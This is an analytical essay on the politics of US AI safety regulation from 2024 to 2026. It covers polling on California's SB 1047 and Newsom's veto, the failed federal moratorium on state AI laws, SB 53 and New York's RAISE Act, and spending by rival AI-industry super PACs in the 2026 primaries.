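Support for SB 1047 in California polls ranged from 28% to 77%, mostly because pollsters told people different things before asking. The highest figure is from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Interviewers said companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards", and gave no opposing argument. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support after giving arguments from both sides, including the worry that the bill would hurt small developers and open-source AI.

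The lowest figure is from a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted just before the final votes. The pollster's memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), includes the full wording. People first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to "determine how AI models can be developed", could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive companies out of the state. The wording included no argument for the bill and no mention of the $100 million threshold, which would have excluded nearly every small startup. Wiener called it a push poll about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the question used language from the bill.

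The most useful poll came in September, when the AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% of voters in favor of SB1047 and 25% against.

| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | What people heard first | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
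| May | David Binder Research, for a sponsor of the bill | The case for safety tests | 77% | Not reported |
| July | AI Policy Institute | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August | Rosenblatt, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | The case against the bill | 28% | 46% |
| September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | Arguments that both sides had agreed on | 62% | 25% |

Most Californians thus probably favored the bill once they heard a fair explanation of it, but their support wasn't very firm. In the September poll, supporters led by 37 points on the first question. The lead was 26 points when people weighed further arguments, such as leaving long-term risks to the federal government, and 15 when they heard which politicians, scientists and companies were on each side.

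These polls also show little about how much the issue mattered to voters. Binder found that 61% considered AI safety rules a "very important" priority for California, but respondents did not have to rank them against housing or crime. None of the three pollsters reported how many people had heard of SB 1047 before the interview, or how many would hold a veto against Newsom. In Gallup's national surveys for August and September 2024, when the legislature was passing the bill and then Newsom had yet to decide on it, nobody named technology as the country's most important problem.

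### The veto and its price

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill was too strict, because it would hold a large model's most basic functions to the same standards as its use in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems were developing.

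He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He never mentioned China, and his economic point was about California, which is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom also announced a group of experts to work on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that one of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against SB 1047 and ran an AI startup. Newsom pointed out that he had recently signed many other AI bills, 17 by Fortune's count.

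No poll seems to have measured whether the veto hurt Newsom's approval rating, and an ordinary poll would probably have missed any drop. Suppose 62% of voters favored the bill and 1% of those turned against him because of the veto. His approval would fall by about 0.6 points at most, well within the margin of error of about 3 points in a poll of 1,000 people. Even if 5% of them had turned against him, the drop would have been only about 3 points and hard to separate from the effects of other events that autumn. Term limits also barred him from running for governor again. It seems safe to say that the veto did him no great political harm, though it may have done a little.

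### Other explanations for the veto

The veto fits the view that AI was a low priority for voters, since Newsom went against a majority that was unlikely to punish him. But he may have thought the bill was bad. Brookings (2024) found that some criticism of the bill came from misrepresentations of its text and some from real disagreement over how to regulate technology. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told KQED that startups would end up paying lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

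In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That is a little unfair, because someone who wants rules based on how AI is used could sincerely make both complaints. Wiener also said, more persuasively, that Newsom's office hadn't raised these objections while there was still time to amend the bill. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that also singled out developers of the largest models, so he can't have been completely opposed to a size threshold. The strictness of SB 1047 probably mattered more to him.

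The industry's importance to the state is at least as plausible an explanation, and Newsom raised it near the start of his message. A governor has reason to worry about losing AI companies even if voters are paying close attention, because they would blame him for lost jobs and tax revenue. In the poll that the Chamber promoted, 80% said it was important for California to lead in AI, but they had first read about the jobs it might bring. If the industry's importance was Newsom's main reason, more attention from voters might not have saved the bill.

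Voters' changeable opinions could also have made the veto easier. Newsom had one poll with a plurality against the bill, and even the fairest poll suggested that a well-funded campaign could shrink the majority for it. Still, he didn't cite any polls in his veto message, and his staff could easily have seen how slanted the Chamber's question was.

The legislature's vote is the main reason to doubt that low salience alone explains the veto. Legislators faced the same inattentive voters as Newsom and passed the bill by more than three to one. They may have believed in it, worried about a future disaster, or found it easy to vote yes knowing that Newsom would make the final decision. Low salience left him as free to choose as they were, so he most likely vetoed the bill because of the industry's influence and his own doubts about it.

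The AI bills that Newsom did sign also suggest that public attention mattered. In mid-September he signed three bills against deceptive AI-made election content, such as deepfakes. People had already noticed this use of AI. In a national survey that spring for Elon University's *AI & Politics '24* (2024), 73% thought it likely that someone would use AI to manipulate social media and influence the presidential election. But these bills also threatened AI developers much less than SB 1047 did, so public attention may not be the only reason they succeeded.

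## 2025: the China argument and the fight over state AI laws

Some opponents of SB 1047 raised competition with China, though Newsom didn't mention China when he vetoed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2025, national leaders made a similar case for light AI rules across the country, arguing that the US should stay ahead of China and that regulation would slow American developers down. This competitiveness argument was part of two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, and of an order that Trump signed after both had failed. California and New York passed AI safety laws anyway.

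### Speeches, hearings and the July plan

Trump canceled Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed close to the best American ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies" while Chinese companies faced no such limits.

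In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Competition with China was a small part of his case. He spent more time arguing that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. He warned against buying cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes" without naming China.

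Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on May 8 called "Winning the AI Race". Its stated purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China. He offered a choice between the light rules that Washington applied to the internet in the 1990s and the "command and control policies of Europe", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025). He also criticized audits and risk assessments, which are two of the main tools in most proposals for AI safety laws. He said they would burden startups, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

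The witnesses, from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, also wanted light regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for 'Light-Touch' AI Regulations*. Two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators that the government should license powerful models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, suggests in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the new administration's actions probably encouraged developers to change their approach. If so, officials helped shape what the companies asked for.

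In July the White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*. It begins by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and calls for freeing companies from "bureaucratic red tape". It also proposes steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But the plan includes research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks. The administration was willing to study some of the dangers but objected to most binding rules.

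### How much members of Congress talk about China

The best count of what members of Congress say about AI covers 2017 to 2019. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 Twitter posts by members about AI and used keywords to identify their themes. Innovation came up in 417 posts and ethics, which included bias and safety, in 413. International competition, mainly with China, came up in only 187, or 13%, but its share grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of AI posts by the end of 2019.

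Schiff also tested whether members followed the public. In weeks when the public posted much more than usual about AI (by one standard deviation), members posted about 22% more. For posts about competition, the increase was only about 4%, which could easily be chance. So members probably didn't get the China theme from the public. Schiff suggests they may have relied on military and foreign policy experts. The evidence is weak, though, because members posted about competition less than once in an average week, so the test could have detected only a large effect. People who post about AI also aren't typical voters.

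Both parties were using the China argument before Trump returned to office. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, lists "AI nationalism" among the ideas that senators and company witnesses shared. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes both parties as wanting to keep China from dominating AI, with Republicans warning against overregulation and Democrats saying that well-designed guardrails can help innovation.

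More recent studies cover more members but use rougher methods. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a researcher had one AI model collect every member's statements on AI and another score them. The search found too little to score for 151 members. Most of the others brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China. Roughly 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of AI that can do most of what people can. The researcher describes seven of them as worried mostly or only about losing a race with China. The researcher warns that the scores are noisy.

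A reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 members of Congress by hand for *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and they often brought up keeping up with China. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The reporter had first labeled a dozen more Democrats as critical, then asked members to check their labels. Democratic staff responded with a wave of anxious calls and emails, after which the reporter moved the dozen out of the critical group. Even in 2026, when most voters wanted more regulation, some Democrats evidently saw a risk in looking hostile to AI.

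Nobody seems to have repeated Schiff's count for 2025, so it isn't clear how much more often members talked about China that year. But the phrase had become routine. In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said he worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

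Preemption is when a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws. Congress usually does this by setting a national rule in their place. In 2025 Republicans proposed to block state AI laws without setting a national rule, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented.

Adam Thierer of R Street had suggested the idea in a 2024 paper, borrowing from a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet transactions. House Republicans released their version in May as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes and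 hiring software, as well as any future version of SB 1047.

The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, learned only afterwards that it contained the moratorium and said she was "adamantly OPPOSED", as The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reports. Listokin (2026), in *Framing AI Regulation in Congress*, examined transcripts of the hearings and floor debates and found that members gave the moratorium little sustained attention. Republicans who discussed it stressed competitiveness and national security, while Democrats talked about privacy, equity, child safety and the procedure. Losing control of advanced AI is not among the main themes Listokin identifies.

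Arnold predicted that legislators who want to go against the public will hide an unpopular measure in a large package, and this looks like a good example. But the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while a separate moratorium would have needed 60 votes, so we can't tell from the packaging alone whether Republicans feared their voters or just wanted to get around Senate Democrats.

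Voters who heard about the moratorium mostly disliked it. On June 18, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they would support Congress blocking states "from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% were in favor and 27% were not sure. Toscano and Bailey's organization, the Institute for Family Studies, is a conservative group that campaigned against the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also opposed it, found similar results among 1,022 voters in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Overall, 59% were opposed. Among Republicans, 50% were opposed and 31% were in favor.

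YouGov's question left out the argument for the moratorium, that companies would struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules while competing with China. The SB 1047 polls suggest that opposition would have been lower if the question had included it. In Common Sense Media's poll, 52% of respondents said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, though conditional questions like this one tend to exaggerate the effect.

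### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Opponents of the moratorium were well organized, though few voters were following it. They included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Another 260 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between the parties, signed a letter described in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. All of these officials had a direct interest in defeating the moratorium, which would have taken power from them. Child-safety groups and musicians also opposed it. So did some of Trump's most loyal supporters, who suspected it was a favor to Big Tech.

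In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision to fit the rules for budget bills. States could still regulate AI, but those that did would risk losing access to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. He then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. They agreed to shorten the period to five years and exempt some state laws on child safety and privacy.

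Blackburn soon backed out, saying the new text didn't do enough for "kids, creators and conservatives", as quoted in IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the compromise would give AI and social media companies new protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Early on July 1, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, the two senators moved to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

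The vote was a clear defeat for the industry. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was a top priority of Microsoft and Meta, and two White House advisers, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had backed it. But the margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus were opposed, four Republicans could defeat it. Once Blackburn pulled out and the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it on the record.

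Senators also did not explain the vote as a defense of AI safety. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to benefit Big Tech billionaires, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Children's online safety was a familiar cause with organized supporters in both parties, unlike testing advanced models for catastrophic risks.

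### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In September, Cruz published a "light-touch" framework that could have led to preemption (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). In November, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

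Opinion had barely moved since June. When YouGov asked about adding such a provision to "a military spending bill", 57% opposed it and 19% favored it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans reject AI preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*. Republicans left the provision out of the bill in early December. The Center Square's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* reports that most members outside the group pushing for it wanted a more cautious approach.

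On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. An earlier draft had already become public. Its main tools, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*, were lawsuits against states and the loss of federal money, and the final order kept both. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to make some broadband money depend on whether a state had such laws. According to the order, American companies are in a race with adversaries that they can win only if they are free of cumbersome rules.

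A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so these laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a state gave in. Trump therefore also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He told them to exempt some kinds of state law, including child protection laws. That exemption looks like a response to the July vote, when child safety had been the most effective argument against the moratorium. He did not include laws on catastrophic risks among the exemptions.

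Trump probably had more freedom on this than the polls on the moratorium suggest. The Fox News poll that Balara reported a week later found little agreement on who should regulate AI. Someone who wants AI rules may not mind if they come from Washington. But Trump was trying to remove the state rules before Congress had passed any national ones, and Congress was moving slowly. The White House published its framework for a bill in March 2026, and Republicans disagreed about how far to go on protecting children online, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

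### Two states pass safety laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener, who wrote both bills, had rewritten SB 53 to follow the advice of the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, about a week after Trump's order. She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

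| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), with the agreed amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same |
| Plans | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
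| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 covers risks that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a model. Developers must publish a report on each new model they release, and the largest developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's version adds an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

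Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its provision for suing developers over disasters. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines.

Officials in two large states passed AI safety laws when few voters were thinking about them, and Hochul did so while preparing to run for reelection. Low salience allowed officials to act but doesn't explain why they did. The content of the laws looks more like Culpepper's quiet politics, with experts and companies doing much to settle the details. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Hochul moved toward a standard that the largest developers already had to meet in California.

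### Why leaders used the China argument

The low-salience explanation is that national leaders put competition first because voters wouldn't punish them for it. The risk to them probably was fairly low. Nothing suggests that Vance or Cruz lost support over AI in 2025, though nobody seems to have measured it. But if voters had been completely irrelevant, leaders wouldn't have needed an argument that sounds good in public. "We must beat China" is easier to defend than "the companies dislike these rules", and choosing an argument for that reason fits what Jacobs and Shapiro call crafted talk.

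Many officials also seem to believe in the threat. Cruz warned about losing AI leadership to China as early as 2016, when AI was an obscure topic and little industry money backed the argument. Brett Guthrie, whose committee wrote the House moratorium, seems to take very powerful AI seriously and to worry mainly about China getting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that some people who promote the race probably believe in it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. As Transformer points out, China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. An official could know this and still worry about China's growing military and commercial use of AI.

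Believing in the threat from China doesn't settle what to do about state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States, but the company still backed SB 53. Roll Call has reported that others used the race to argue for coal power, faster permits or limits on chip exports. On December 8, three days before signing his order on state laws, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. If his main aim had been to hold China back, he would have had better reason to stop that sale than to fight a California reporting law. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own, so the policy isn't necessarily insincere. But it suggests that people who are concerned about China can still disagree about most of AI policy.

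Donors and lobbyists help explain why the China argument so often led to lighter rules. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the July plan and used it to support every policy it proposed. Transformer has its own stake in this debate, since its main funder also pays for work on AI safety. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and several of his AI advisers came from technology companies or their investors. Companies had made the argument for years. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones, and the AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* describes how the largest companies used the idea of a race to oppose regulation.

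This evidence shows that companies had access and made the argument constantly, but not that they changed anyone's mind. One policy expert told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium was an exception, failing twice even though its supporters invoked China and two of the world's richest companies made it a priority. The industry's large super PACs began to form in August 2025, too late to affect the first vote.

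Some officials may have misread their voters. After his May hearing, Cruz called AI a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and suggested that Trump's victory had helped clear the way for winning the AI race, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Little in the polls supports that reading, since even most Trump voters wanted some AI rules. It's unclear whether Cruz believed it, and no study seems to have asked members of Congress to estimate support for AI rules, as Broockman and Skovron did for background checks. Misreading can't explain much of what happened after June, because by then the results on the moratorium were public and governors were writing to Congress about it.

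The public wants to beat China in AI, so leaders who called for that weren't defying public opinion. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37% called American leadership in AI "critical". But the polls on speed and caution show much less support for weakening safety rules to reach that goal. By talking mainly about the goal, leaders could stay close to public opinion in what they said while departing from it in policy.

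Sincere belief combined with pressure from companies probably explains most of what national leaders wanted, and low salience explains why trying to get it seemed safe. Low salience fits some events of 2025 much better than others:

| Event | Does low salience help explain it? |
| --- | --- |
| Vance's speech and the July plan | Yes. Both played down rules that most voters wanted, at no obvious cost. |
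| The House passing the moratorium | Yes. Even a member who voted for it hadn't noticed it. |
| The Senate removing it | Not much. Few voters were following the issue, and the industry still lost. |
| The failure of preemption in the defense bill | Not much, for the same reason. |
| Trump's December order | Partly. He went against most voters, but told his advisers to spare child-safety laws. |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only in that it left governors free to choose. |

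The two defeats in Congress are evidence against the idea that companies win whenever voters aren't paying attention. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that officials follow organized groups when few votes are at stake, because in 2025 there were organized groups on both sides. AI safety also benefited from allies who cared mostly about other issues. Senators never had to decide that year whether AI safety rules were worth defending for their own sake, as they would have if Republicans had proposed to block only laws like SB 53 and left alone the ones protecting children and musicians.

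## August 2025 to June 2026: donations, lobbying and the first AI-funded primaries

Most of the pressure on Congress over state AI laws in 2025 came from governors, companies and advocacy groups, not from large numbers of voters. The 2026 primaries gave both sides another way to influence officials. By paying for ads, donors can help decide who holds office even if the people who see the ads never think about AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Little of the money with a known source came from ordinary voters.

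### Two networks with rival donors

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025 and announced about $100 million for it. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that they wanted to defeat candidates who favor stricter regulation. The group's main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The group also makes the competitiveness argument, opposing policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or slow the spread of AI's benefits, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

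The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, backing friendly candidates in both parties, and Congress then passed a major crypto bill (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Trump also wanted that bill, so Fairshake's spending doesn't fully explain why it passed. But its example suggested that an industry could buy goodwill in Congress on a subject few voters followed.

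Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. But its election filings for the same period showed $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure probably includes pledges, and may also include money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

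Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which also doesn't have to name its donors and passes money to three super PACs. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million in February 2026, and its total had reached $40 million by November, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Anthropic doesn't allow Public First to spend this money on elections. That keeps the company at some distance from the ads, though a gift for public education can free up other donations to pay for them. Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

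| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Anthropic, nongovernmental organizations |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| State AI laws | Wants one national standard to override them | Wants to keep them unless Congress passes strong rules |
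| Spending for or against candidates by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

The spending figures come from Citation Needed, a tracker by the writer Molly White, and cover all the races each network entered. The networks spent similar amounts, which is unusual in a fight over regulating an industry.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their spending might lead one to expect. Leading the Future supports some guardrails and told CNBC it backed the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The networks disagree mainly about how strict the rules should be and what should happen to state laws until a federal law passes.

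### The March primaries

The first contests were in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. In Texas, American Mission spent about $747,000 through late February on Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open House seat, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The group's ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only to say that he supported investment in Texas to "defeat China". The group paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting him, and he won the nomination.

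In North Carolina, Public First spent over $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who beat Nida Allam, a county commissioner who wanted a moratorium on data centers. Allam attacked Foushee because an AI-linked group was spending on her behalf, and Justice Democrats, a progressive group, ran an ad with the same complaint. The race was awkward for Public First, which wants stricter safety rules but was attacked for its AI links and opposed the candidate who was tougher on data centers.

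By early July, 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had finished their primaries, and 25 of them had won. The exception was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, on whom Think Big had spent more than $1 million. Every candidate Public First backed had won except Alex Bores in New York.

These records are poor evidence that the money worked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Two of Public First's Texas candidates were heavy favorites before it spent anything. The political scientist Brian Roberts told The Texas Tribune that the groups choose candidates who already agree with them on policy, so a win doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

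### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The only race in which both networks spent heavily was in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safe Democratic seat. Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir data scientist, entered the primary in October 2025. He had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. The group had accepted the weaker law that Governor Hochul signed, but still objected to Bores for pushing the stronger one.

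An early ad did discuss AI policy, saying that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Think Big then turned to immigration, which matters a lot to Manhattan Democrats. One of its ads said that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left the company, Palantir, because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Jobs and Democracy answered with an ad about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat, while Bores's rivals said he was a pawn in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic.

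Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, added $3.3 million through his own super PAC. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

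Micah Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, roughly four points behind, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

Lasher also supported AI safety rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes his support for a moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said before the vote that his group preferred Bores but was comfortable with Lasher: "We win either way." About three-quarters of voters chose Bores or Lasher, so the result was not a defeat for AI safety, though both men also campaigned on many other issues and their votes can't all be counted as votes for it.

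Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. He had a base on the West Side, while Bores represented part of the East Side. Any of these advantages could account for a four-point difference.

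Some of Bores's allies argue that the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In March, after nearly $2 million of attacks, Leading the Future's poll had him at 11% and Public First's had him at 20%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. Bores finished at around 35%.

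But supporters had also spent more than $18 million to help Bores by June, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from voters resenting the attacks. The backlash was clearest among donors. Larsen said his decision to spend "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates like Bores. Bores might have had far less money and attention if Leading the Future had ignored him.

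The primary shows that a politician with a strong AI safety record can nearly win despite $8 million spent against them, provided that someone else spends twice as much to help. Few state legislators could count on that much help. A single primary in one of the richest and most Democratic districts in the country can't show whether AI safety wins votes, especially when the two leading candidates agreed on it. A better test would be a race between two otherwise similar candidates, one for a safety law and one against it, with polls on how many voters knew the candidates disagreed about the law.

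### Why the ads left out AI

The groups' ads were mostly about subjects other than AI. The Texas Tribune found that most of them made no explicit mention of AI, and Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns up to the general election, found that they often left it out. *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News story from about late February, slightly overstates this when it says that the ads in the first congressional primaries had not mentioned AI at all, since the early ad about the RAISE Act did. Both networks also ran ads that praised or criticized Trump, depending on which party's voters would see them.

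Groups buy ads to win races, and AI may not be the best subject for that. If an immigration ad would win over 300 of the 10,000 people who see it and an AI ad only 100, a group that cares only about AI should still buy the immigration ad. Carson more or less said so to NBC: "we know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have also long run ads about other subjects.

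Leading the Future had a second reason to keep AI out of its ads. Most voters want more AI regulation, so an ad explaining the group's position could have hurt the candidate it was meant to help. The group would have had to avoid the subject even if voters cared about AI a great deal.

Public First didn't have that problem, since its position was popular. It had the most to gain from making AI safety a voting issue, and it had money, polls and professional advice, but in most races it chose to talk about something else. That choice is therefore better evidence of how much the issue matters to voters, though it could have been a mistake. Candidates' own ads were also mostly about Trump or the economy.

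The exceptions fit this explanation, because when the safety side did bring up AI in these Republican races, it chose children and foreign rivals rather than tests for dangerous models. In February, Public First Action ran an ad for Senator Marsha Blackburn that promoted her children's online safety bill and her bill for a national AI framework, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Defending Our Values backed Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries.

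As a result, candidates who won with AI money had usually not asked voters to support any particular AI policy. News coverage of the spending may have done more than the ads to make people think about AI.

### Donations and pressure from citizens

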